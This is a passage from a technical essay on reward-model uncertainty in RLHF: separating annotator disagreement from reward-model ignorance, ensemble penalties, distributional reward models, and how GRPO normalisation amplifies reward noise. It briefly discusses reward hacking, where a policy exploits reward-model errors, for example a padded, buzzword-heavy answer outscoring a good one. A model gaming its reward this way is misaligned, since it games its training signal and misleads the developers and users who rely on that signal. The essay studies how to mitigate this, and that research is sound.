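| Both equally | $-e^{-r}$ | $z$ | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Only uncertainty about the reward model | $r$ | $-e^{-z}$ | 1 | 0.57 |
| Only output variability | $-e^{-r}$ | $-\ln(-z)$ | 0.57 | 1 |

A single curve can produce only the first two rows. In the second row, $\varphi$ is straight, but the concave $u$ still accounts for possible errors in the reward model because it penalises both kinds of spread. A concave $\varphi$ adds further caution about the reward model.

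The third row uses the same exponential function as the entropic formula for combining an ensemble's scores, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* applies that formula to each output separately before averaging over outputs. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one reward model scores answers A and B at 2 and 0, and the other scores them at 0 and 2. At $\beta=1$, the entropic formula gives each answer, and therefore an equal mix of them, a value of 0.57. The smooth model gives the mix a value of 1, because its average reward is 1 whichever reward model is right. The mix benefits a developer who cares about the average over many conversations, but a user who asks only once has an even chance of getting the worse answer.

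### What averages out over many conversations

Output variability matters less to a developer as the number of conversations grows. If rewards vary between outputs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model has an error with standard deviation $\tau$ that is the same in every conversation, then the average over $n$ conversations has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tau^2.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the two terms are equal at 100 conversations. After a million, output variability contributes a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the shared error still contributes 0.1. This is an argument for worrying about error in the reward model rather than variability in the outputs.

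The reward model's errors affect the overall average more when they are shared across topics. If the model makes independent errors on 100 equally common topics, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the overall average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. An error that applies to every topic, such as overrating lists, doesn't shrink when averaged.

But even independent errors do harm if the policy selects for them, because the selected errors don't average to zero. In the earlier choice among five familiar and five unfamiliar answers, picking the highest-scoring answer loses 0.84 points per conversation, and averaging over a million conversations doesn't reduce that loss. Pessimism therefore helps against independent errors as well as shared ones.

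The averaging argument also gives a reason to use the two-function formula that doesn't rely on ambiguity aversion. Suppose a developer values each user's outcome by $u$, and applies a concave function $U$ to the average over all her users, perhaps because a failure that affects everyone at once would be hard to reverse. For a given reward model, the average of $u$ over many conversations settles at its expected value. Her expected utility therefore approaches

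$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[U\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(r_\theta(x,y))\big]\Big)\Big],$$

which is the smooth model with $U$ in place of $\varphi$. With only one conversation, the same developer would be applying a single curve to the pooled score. How far the two attitudes come apart thus depends partly on how many conversations one training decision affects.

### Rare and severe harm

Suppose a policy recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in 10,000. Over a million conversations, about 100 people receive that advice. The large number of conversations makes this count predictable, probably between 80 and 120, but doesn't lower it. Giving good answers to other people doesn't help those who received the dangerous advice.

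Averaging over users removes the developer's uncertainty about the total, but it doesn't remove the reason for a curved $u$. The average of $u(r)$ over a million users is close to the expected value of $u(r)$, so the curvature still has its full effect.

A curve is necessary here because rewards measure how reliably people choose an answer, not how much harm the rejected answer would do. If the dangerous dose scores 6 points below a good answer, giving it once in 10,000 conversations lowers the average reward by only 0.0006. A developer who maximised the average would accept that in exchange for a slightly warmer tone in the other conversations.

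The log-sigmoid utility corrects only a little of this. It gives the drop from 2 to −4 about five times as much weight, relative to a small improvement to an answer that scores 2, as the raw reward does. If the harm is a thousand times worse than its score indicates, the developer needs a judgement of severity from a source other than the comparisons.

### What new labels are worth

Paying for more labels can reduce only one of the two kinds of spread. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Suppose the familiar answer for the woman on blood thinners has a known reward of 1, and a new answer about her medicines is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. The new answer is worth 0 on average, so a risk-neutral developer would give the familiar one. A developer who could first find out which value was correct would get 3 half the time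 and 1 the other half. That averages 2, so the information is worth 1 point per conversation.

Now suppose the developer knows that the policy's answers about medicines are worth 3 half the time and −3 half the time. The average is again 0, but knowing it more precisely would not change her choice, so more labels would be worth nothing. (Checking each answer before sending it would help, but that is a different measure from training the reward model.)

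Depeweg and colleagues derive a similar result for information measured by entropy. If $\mathcal{W}$ stands for the model's unknown parameters and $y$ for a new label, the expected reduction in uncertainty about $\mathcal{W}$ is

$$H(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}}\big[H(y\mid\mathcal{W})\big].$$

The first term is total uncertainty about the label and the second is its aleatoric part, so the difference is the epistemic part. If a coin is known to be fair, both terms equal 1 bit and a toss gives no information about the coin. The second term is 0 for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and one toss shows which.

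Ignorance is necessary for labels to be valuable, but not sufficient. If the familiar answer were worth 5, the developer would choose it whatever she learned about the other, so the same labels would be worthless. Annotator noise also lowers the value of labels. In the blood-thinner example, one vote between the two answers is worth 0.84 points if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. If half of all votes were random, it would be worth only 0.17.

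While a developer is still collecting data, the same epistemic uncertainty that calls for pessimism is a reason to explore. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, expect an agent to learn faster if it samples one plausible model and takes the action that looks best under it. The agent would learn less by exploring wherever outcomes are random, and doing so might be dangerous.

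### The risk-neutral Bayesian's objection

A risk-neutral Bayesian with a correct posterior would see no need for pessimism. The ordinary RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior leaves only the mean reward $\bar r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Two answers with the same mean reward should be treated the same, however uncertain one of them is. Klibanoff and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model, in which only the average of the possible probabilities matters when $\varphi$ is linear.

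A correct posterior mean already discounts high scores on unfamiliar answers, which is much of what pessimism is meant to do. Suppose unfamiliar answers have true rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores one of them at 3 with an error of standard deviation 2. The posterior mean is $3\times1/(1+4)=0.6$, so a Bayesian would choose a familiar answer worth 1 without applying any penalty. The two approaches differ on low scores, where the posterior mean raises a score of −3 to −0.6 and a penalty would lower it further.

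Bayesian calculations can even favour uncertain answers. *A Unifying Lens* includes an optimistic derivation that treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an output is optimal and averages this probability over the posterior. The effective reward is then $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is never below the mean. For the ensemble in which eight members score an answer 2 and two score it −2, the effective reward is 1.78 at $\beta=1$, compared with a mean of 1.2 and a pessimistic value of −0.46. All three values come from the same posterior, but the optimistic formula gives extra weight to high rewards and the pessimistic formula gives extra weight to low ones. A developer therefore can't choose between them from the posterior alone.

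The most practical reply to the Bayesian is that nobody has the correct posterior. The spread of an ensemble, for instance, leaves out errors that all its members share. In economics, Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, describe the preferences of someone who dislikes ambiguity about which model is right and also worries that the models are misspecified. A wrong posterior is a weaker argument for pessimism than it seems, because developers compute the penalty from that same posterior. According to *A Unifying Lens*, the penalty's usefulness depends on the variance tracking the true epistemic uncertainty. When it doesn't, a KL penalty or new labels may help more than a larger penalty on the ensemble's variance.

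A different reply is that ambiguity aversion is a reasonable preference. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories for beliefs that no Bayesian prior can quantify. For example, a developer who has never seen annotators judge advice about a new drug may feel that any exact probability would be made up.

The Bayesian can answer that such preferences make plans unstable. Suppose someone who follows maxmin holds the bet on black or yellow and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each possible mix of balls separately, the chance of black is now between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so she would prefer the bet on red or yellow. If she had learned that the ball was yellow, both bets would have paid the same. She therefore prefers the other bet in one case and is indifferent in the other, although she preferred her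 original bet before she learned anything. A developer who retrains as labels arrive could abandon her plans in the same predictable way.

The smooth model also fits some kinds of missing knowledge better than others. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model an axiomatic foundation and study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. A reward model trained on too few comparisons fits this case, but one that lacks the features needed to represent the true reward does not.

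A Bayesian can most easily accept the reply that appeals to unequal stakes. Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance that training produces a policy worse than the reference. A developer may well want to keep this chance small, since a bad release reaches all her users and they already have a policy that works. A curved utility over the overall result can explain this preference without any aversion to ambiguity. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for small updates and normally distributed errors, this chance is lowest when developers measure distance from the reference policy by the full covariance of the reward errors. A separate penalty on each output ignores how those errors covary. The chance of ending up worse is a crude goal, though, because a policy that is 0.01 points worse counts the same as a ruinous one.

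### One aversion or two

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) argues for treating both kinds of uncertainty together, so that a policy learned from a fixed dataset avoids bad outcomes whether they come from randomness in the environment or from gaps in the data. The method trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state after each action. At each simulated step it samples several possible next states from the whole ensemble and, when it uses CVaR, continues from one of the worst. Randomness within a model and disagreement between models both widen the range of sampled states, so the policy learns to avoid both.

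They tested the method on a currency-exchange task and a simulated HIV treatment, with scores scaled to range from about 0 to 100. The table gives the average score over all runs and over the worst 10%.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
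| One model, no ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the worst results but lowered the average, and the ensemble made little difference. This looks like a choice between gambles with known odds. On the HIV task, risk aversion and the ensemble each raised both the average and the worst results, as they would if they kept the policy away from errors in the model. The HIV evidence is weaker because the average result without risk aversion varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 30. Rigter and colleagues also tuned the risk level by testing policies in the real environment, which someone limited to a fixed dataset could not do.

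Their formula for a joint penalty assumes that the two kinds of uncertainty are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ for the outputs and $\sigma_E$ for the reward model. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ then subtracts $1.755\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$ from the average. With an output spread of 1 and a reward-model error of 0.1, the penalty is 1.764, and removing the error would lower it by only 0.009. The joint penalty therefore barely depends on reward-model error, the one component that would remain after a million conversations. It is more sensible for a user who asks a single question, since a bad answer harms her equally whichever source it came from.

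Depeweg and colleagues made the case for separate weights in 2017. Their policies minimise a cost, and at each time step the method adds the penalty

$$\sqrt{\beta^2\,(\text{epistemic variance})+\gamma^2\,(\text{aleatoric variance})},$$

where $\beta$ is a weight chosen by the user, not the KL coefficient. They show that the epistemic variance equals the expected squared gap between the cost that the model predicts and the true cost, provided the posterior is correct. On a simulator of an industrial plant, the best trade-off between cost and this gap came with $\gamma=0$, and any penalty on randomness made results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-off came with $\gamma=7.5$, probably because the noisy conditions are the ones in which turbulence raises the cost. No single value of $\gamma$ would have suited both. The comparison does favour the epistemic penalty somewhat, because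 the gap between predicted and true cost was one of the two measures of success.

Separate weights are useful only if the developer can measure the two parts of the uncertainty separately. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in the kind of network Depeweg and colleagues used, a common approximation could reproduce the training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately. A joint method needs only the total uncertainty. However, Rigter and colleagues suggest adjusting the two aversions independently in future work, because this might matter when the estimate of either source is poorly calibrated.

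Neither set of experiments carries over directly to language models. In both, the aleatoric uncertainty came from an environment that the agent could avoid but not control. When a language model writes an answer, as *A Unifying Lens* notes, adding a token has no random consequences. The variability comes from the policy's own sampling, which the developer can control. (Conversations over several turns are closer to the original setting, because users' replies are unpredictable.)

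The two parts are also easier to separate when training a language model, because a developer can sample as many outputs as she likes and have every reward model score the same ones. She doesn't have to infer from data already collected how much each part contributed to the spread. She can then give the epistemic part more weight when a training decision will affect many users.

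## How one kind of spread is taken for another

A developer needs to know which kind of spread she is looking at to choose sensibly between a risk attitude and pessimism. As described earlier, she can mistake hard prompts for unlucky outputs if she pools a tail across prompts, and arbitrary zero points for ignorance if she doesn't centre the scores in an ensemble. Other mistakes arise from the usual way of fitting a reward model, from newer reward models that predict a variance, and from a popular algorithm for training policies.

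### A split vote read as a small difference in quality

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers depends only on their vote shares, not on how strongly annotators feel. A 75% vote gives a gap of $\ln(75/25)$, or 1.10, and a 95% vote gives $\ln(95/5)$, or 2.94. Suppose answer A is worth 1 point more than B to 75% of users but 10 points less to the other 25%, who have a condition that makes A's advice harmful. A is 1.75 points worse on average, yet its reward is 1.10 higher. If answer C is worth 0.1 points more than D to 95% of users and 0.1 points less to the rest, C is only 0.09 points better on average, yet its reward is 2.94 higher.

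The gap of 1.10 can arise because annotators wavered over two similar answers or because a quarter of them firmly rejected A. A developer who sees the gap may conclude that A is slightly better for everyone, which is a reasonable guess in the first case but wrong in the second.

Reward models often give contested pairs a gap no smaller than the gap for agreed pairs. The Bradley-Terry model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to majority votes was about 80% confident on both, but its confidence fell to 66% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Its confidence therefore partly reflected whether two answers were equally good, but not whether people disagreed about which was better. This may be because tied answers tend to be alike, while contested answers differ conspicuously in length or formatting. A language model acting as judge showed the same pattern on the MultiPref dataset, naming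 a winner for 73% of agreed pairs, 74% of contested pairs and 43% of ties.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could identify the contested pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher score for disagreement than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of disagreement.

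| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
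| Predicted distribution of five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, which means that contested pairs tended to have the larger gaps. The last three models treat the reward of an answer as a distribution instead of a single number. The better of the two mean-and-variance models also learns from how strongly annotators preferred one answer. It assumes that an annotator reports a tie when she sees a reward difference below 0.5, a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference above 1.5.

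Suppose the difference averages zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, divided equally between the two answers. A forced choice would give a 50 to 50 split in both cases, so only the strength labels can distinguish them.

This repair only partly works. Even the best model in the table ranks a contested pair above an agreed one just 65% of the time. Its spread also combines disagreement with annotator noise, because no annotator judged the same pair twice.

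### A variance that could mean disagreement or ignorance

The weaker mean-and-variance model in the table uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which learns from choices alone. It gives each answer a normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and predicts

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A single pair can't determine both the means and the variances. A mean gap of 1 with a summed variance of 2 gives a probability of 76%, and so does a gap of 2 with a summed variance of 8. Doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance leaves all the predictions unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons would not determine the overall scale.

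Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, avoid the problem of scale by averaging the Bradley-Terry logistic function over the two normal reward distributions. The preference probability for a single pair still doesn't determine both the gap between the mean rewards and their variance. A gap of 1 with no variance and a gap of 2 with a summed variance of 7.6 both give a 73% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

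Comparisons with other answers can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose all the variance comes from answer A. Against a new answer whose reward is 2 points lower than B's, A should win 95% of the time under the first explanation but only 89% under the second. The network must learn such differences from repeated comparisons of the same answer or of similar ones.

In this way the network learns how inconsistent people's choices are, whether from noise or disagreement. A lack of data doesn't affect the loss in this way. If annotators never compared any answer about blood thinners, no term in the loss depends directly on the variance for such an answer. The network extrapolates from other answers, and the variance it predicts may be large or small.

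Several other methods learn a spread from ratings. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) predicts a mean and variance for ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and builds an ensemble of three such models. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles of the ratings, the values below which given fractions of the ratings fall. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a probability to every point on a rating scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two measures of spread, but for game-like and robotic tasks instead of language models.

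| Method | What the spread is learned from | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Choices between two answers | Lowering rewards during training |
| Lou and colleagues, single model | Ratings of each attribute | Discarding or penalising uncertain answers |
| Lou and colleagues, ensemble | Differences between three models with different random seeds | Discarding or penalising uncertain answers |
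| Dorka | Ratings of each attribute | Penalising answers on which people disagree |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Choices, some with labels of good, normal or bad | Measuring both the model's confidence and annotators' disagreement |
| Singha | Differences between value estimates, and between three simulated annotators | Discounting rewards during training |

### Sun and colleagues' tests

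Sun and colleagues don't use the predicted variance directly as their measure of uncertainty. They use the overlap between one answer's reward distribution and those of many other answers, measured by the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\mathrm{BC}=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

This similarity measure equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 for distributions that are far apart. The method averages it over the other answers, multiplies the average by a chosen weight, and subtracts the result from the reward.

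Two simulations tested the measure. The first imitated inconsistent labelling by reversing a fraction of the training preferences. Average uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed and then fell, because the model became confident in the opposite preferences. The second imitated ignorance by testing the model on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese text and Japanese text. Uncertainty was 0.031 on familiar chat data and between 0.046 and 0.065 on the five unfamiliar datasets, an increase of 48% to 110%.

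The first test doesn't show that the model learned a useful variance, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with an arbitrary constant variance would also pass it. Suppose annotators prefer one answer 95% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the labels cuts this to 72.5%, which reduces the Bradley-Terry gap from 2.94 to 0.97. Reversing half reduces the gap to zero. As the means move closer together, the distributions overlap more, even if every answer has the same fixed variance. The increase on unfamiliar text is better evidence of a response to ignorance, but it could also occur if unfamiliar answers all scored near the middle of the range.

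The two simulations also raise the same number, so a developer who sees high uncertainty for the answer about blood thinners can't tell whether annotators disagreed about such answers or never saw any.

Overlap is also a poor guide to reliability because an output can overlap little with earlier outputs even when the reward model is uncertain about it. Suppose three earlier outputs have mean rewards of −2, 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1. A new output with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 has an average overlap of 0.74 with them. Another new output, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, has an average overlap of only 0.20 because its mean is so far from theirs. The first output gets the larger penalty, although the reward model is less certain about the second, whose score is suspiciously high.

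The penalty nevertheless seemed to help when Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy. They scored its outputs with a second reward model fitted to the other half of the preference data. When they trained the policy with an ordinary reward model, this score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the new model and its penalty, the score rose until about step 3,000 and reached a higher peak. The true improvement may be smaller, because the second reward model learned from the same kinds of data as the first and probably shared some of its errors.

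### Ratings and what their spread measures

Lou and colleagues call the variance of a single model aleatoric and the differences between models in their ensemble epistemic. Ratings have an advantage over choices here because they fix the zero point and make the ensemble's scores directly comparable. But the single-model variance has two problems.

One concerns how the model learns it. In the version that scored highest on RewardBench, the model draws a random rating from its predicted distribution and minimises the squared distance from the recorded rating $R$. If the distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average loss over these draws is

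$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-R)^2\big]=(\mu-R)^2+s^2.$$

This is lowest at $s=0$, however widely the annotators' ratings vary, so any spread that remains after training reflects incomplete optimisation or limits of the network and does not estimate disagreement. The other version uses maximum likelihood, which does fit the variance to the ratings, but it scored lower on the benchmark.

The other problem is that Lou and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, whose public version then gave only one combined rating per answer and attribute. The training data therefore probably didn't include differing ratings of the same answer from two annotators. If so, the model's variance would measure how far the combined ratings fall from its predictions, and that gap can be large because the model fails to capture something about the answer.

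Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources are hard to distinguish, but argue that high uncertainty of either kind means the model can't make a reliable prediction. This is wrong for disagreement among annotators. If a hundred thousand annotators split evenly over whether an answer should list warning signs, a reward model can predict the split very confidently. Filtering out that answer removes useful information about a real disagreement. Penalising it may be defensible, but not on the grounds that the model's prediction is unreliable.

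Dorka states explicitly that his quantiles describe aleatoric uncertainty, and he applies the concave utility $-e^{-\lambda r}$ to penalise answers that some people rate very low. Suppose 75% of annotators give an answer 5 and the rest give it 1. The average is 4, but at $\lambda=1$ the answer has the same expected utility as one that everyone rates 2.33. Adding more annotators would not remove this penalty, and it shouldn't, because the penalty is meant to protect the people who dislike the answer. Dorka reports that a policy trained with this utility gave fewer extremely bad responses.

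A reward model that combines attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles can show disagreement about the overall rating where none exists. Suppose half the annotators rate an answer 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every annotator's overall rating is 3. But the lower quartile of each attribute is 1 and the upper quartile is 5, so averaging the quantiles gives an overall distribution that is half 1s and half 5s. The method is correct only if the annotators who give the lowest ratings on one attribute also give the lowest on the others.

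*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model lacks confidence, and several peaks in the same distribution as a sign that annotators disagree. But a model could give equal probability to ratings of 2 and 8 either because it predicts that annotators would split evenly between them, or because it predicts that they would all choose the same one but can't determine which.

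Singha measures disagreement among annotators and disagreement among models separately, then discounts rewards for both. The method assumes that errors in the reward grow with each kind of disagreement. For annotators, this is plausible if they are making random mistakes, as in Singha's tests with simulated noise. It may not hold if they have different values, because the average reward may be known exactly even though they disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots.

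### Learning the two spreads separately

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train separate parts of a text classifier on different targets, because a single probability can't distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. One part learns to predict how much annotators' labels vary. Another learns to predict the size of the classifier's own errors, with a penalty that pulls it towards a prior. The underlying language model stays frozen, so training one part can't alter the other.

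The two resulting estimates had a correlation below 0.1, while those from standard methods were strongly correlated. A low correlation alone proves little, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. A more persuasive result is that, on a set of questions with known answer frequencies, the estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.78 with the true ambiguity.

The training targets also overlap somewhat. If the recorded label comes from one random annotator, and a fraction $p$ of annotators would give it, even a perfect prediction of $p$ has an average error of $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 for an even split and 0.095 when 95% agree. A network that learns to predict errors will therefore count some ambiguity as ignorance. Conversely, a handful of annotators is too few to measure disagreement well. If people split 80 to 20 on an item, five annotators will all agree 33% of the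 time.

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies a similar design to preference data. Its model learns the average preference and the spread of preferences separately. On artificial data with known answers, the model ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline, without losing accuracy on disagreement. On contested pairs from HelpSteer3, it reduced the correlation between its estimates of disagreement and epistemic uncertainty.

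The paper uses these estimates to decide whether to add annotators for an item or preserve the disagreement. The evidence for this decision rule so far is a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, in which the rule's choices went in the predicted direction.

### Noise magnified by group normalisation

Reward-model errors can also pass for real differences between a policy's outputs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm introduced in 2024, draws several outputs for each prompt and gives output $i$ the advantage

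$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose four answers to one prompt are equally good, but errors in the reward model give them scores of 3.00, 3.00, 3.05 and 3.05. Four answers to another prompt differ in quality and score 1, 1, 3 and 3. The standard deviations are 0.025 and 1, so subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. A difference of 0.05 caused by error then has the same weight in training as a real difference of 2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

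Dividing a prompt's rewards by $s$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$ for that prompt. If $\beta=0.1$ and $s$ stayed at its initial value, the optimal policy would favour the higher-scoring answers by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, in both examples. Without the division, the factor for the first prompt would be only 1.6.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing each reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true value and the error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\tau^2$. Across a large group, the fraction of the variance in advantages that comes from error is then

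$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

Normalisation makes the total variance 1 whatever this fraction is. A fixed reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so the "noise" here is error that varies irregularly between outputs. It is therefore epistemic, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of reward noise, the lower limit on the squared error of the gradient (the direction in which training changes the policy) is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If one prompt's rewards have a tenth of the standard deviation of another's, its limit is 100 times higher.

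Dividing by the standard deviation does much less harm when a program marks answers right or wrong. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case there is no update, or between 0.33 and 0.5. Rewards from a learned model can have a standard deviation that is much smaller but not zero.

Even when rewards are based on vote shares, the advantage may not reflect how many people agreed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on language models that recommend items, considers rewards equal to the share of 40 people who named an item. If one of eight recommendations scores 1/40 and the rest score 0, its advantage is 2.65. If all 40 people named that item and the rest still score 0, its reward is 1 but its advantage is still 2.65. The researchers describe this example as a worst case. One training run with such rewards diverged, and its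 KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, but a model with 2 billion parameters trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its outputs.

### Should developers stop dividing?

The simplest repair is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the handling of the standard deviation as the important difference between such methods. As the noise explanation predicts, leaving out the division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* improved both the quality and the variety of outputs when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

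*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that the division also makes training more stable by reducing the influence of prompts whose rewards vary widely. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, while GRPO without the division never did. Normalising each reward separately before combining them produced it 81% of the time. Some scaling is therefore useful when rewards differ in size, even if the spread within one small group is a poor choice of scale.

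One compromise is to divide rewards by their standard deviation across a whole batch of prompts. This keeps rewards on a convenient scale without amplifying the differences within a group when they are only noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that training with averaged votes kept improving with this scaling, though dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave better results at 2 billion parameters.

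*Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators, calls the apparent differences within a group of near-identical scores an "illusory advantage". It replaces separate scores with comparisons between the images in a group, which should help if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. But if a judge must pick a winner even between equally good images, chance alone will spread out their win rates. When four equal images are each compared once with every other, the typical standard deviation of their win rates is 0.29, not much lower than the 0.37 for a perfectly consistent ranking of four different images.

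### Weighting advantages by reliability

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, published in June, try to separate real differences from noise. Their reward model predicts quantiles of an answer's rating and derives an interval that should contain the rating 90% of the time. They adjust the intervals on ratings that the model hasn't seen in training, and convert each width to a noise variance $n_i^2$. If $s^2$ is the variance of the group's scores, they estimate the variance of the true rewards as $s_{\text{true}}^2=\max(0,\,s^2-\overline{n^2})$ plus a tiny constant, where $\overline{n^2}$ is the average noise variance. The advantage becomes

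$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s_{\text{true}}^2}{s_{\text{true}}^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_{\text{true}}}.$$

If every output in a group is equally noisy, this multiplies the ordinary advantage by about $s_{\text{true}}/s$. With accurate noise estimates, the advantages shrink almost to zero in the group whose rewards differ by only 0.05 and hardly change in the group whose rewards differ by 2.

Pan and colleagues give another example of the problem. A user asks for a brief tip, and the policy writes four answers. A good, short one scores 8.0. A long one full of bold text and repeated buzzwords scores 20.0, which raises the group's mean to 9.0. GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15.

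The division in the standardisation reduces the unreliable score's influence, although they blame standardisation for amplifying it. Without the division, the advantages would be 11 for the long answer and −1 for the good one. The good answer's advantage is negative because the outlier raised the mean, and the new formula still subtracts that mean. If the noise variances are 1 for the three ordinary answers and 100 for the long one, the new formula lowers the long answer's advantage to 0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's, to −0.22. Giving noisy scores less weight in the mean would lower the mean to about 5.4 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

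Pan and colleagues also overestimate the noise when they calculate it from the interval width. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre. They divide its full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. If the true rewards in a group have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the observed variance is 1.5. The formula subtracts 2 instead of 0.5, so its result implies that the answers don't differ.

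The intervals also mix disagreement among raters with uncertainty about the average rating. They have to cover individual ratings, so an answer that people rate very differently gets a wide interval even if the model estimates its average rating precisely. The method then repeats the mistake of treating disagreement as a sign that the answer's score is unreliable. The calibration holds only for answers like those in the original data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when training moves the policy towards unfamiliar outputs.

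Pan and colleagues' main experiments test predictions on fixed datasets. For each method, they measured how much of the variation in ratings it explained on the half of each dataset where it was most confident. Their method explained 54.3% on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. These gains are fairly small, and each method was tested on a different half of the data. Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better policies in the abstract, but they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

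### Finding the source by changing one thing

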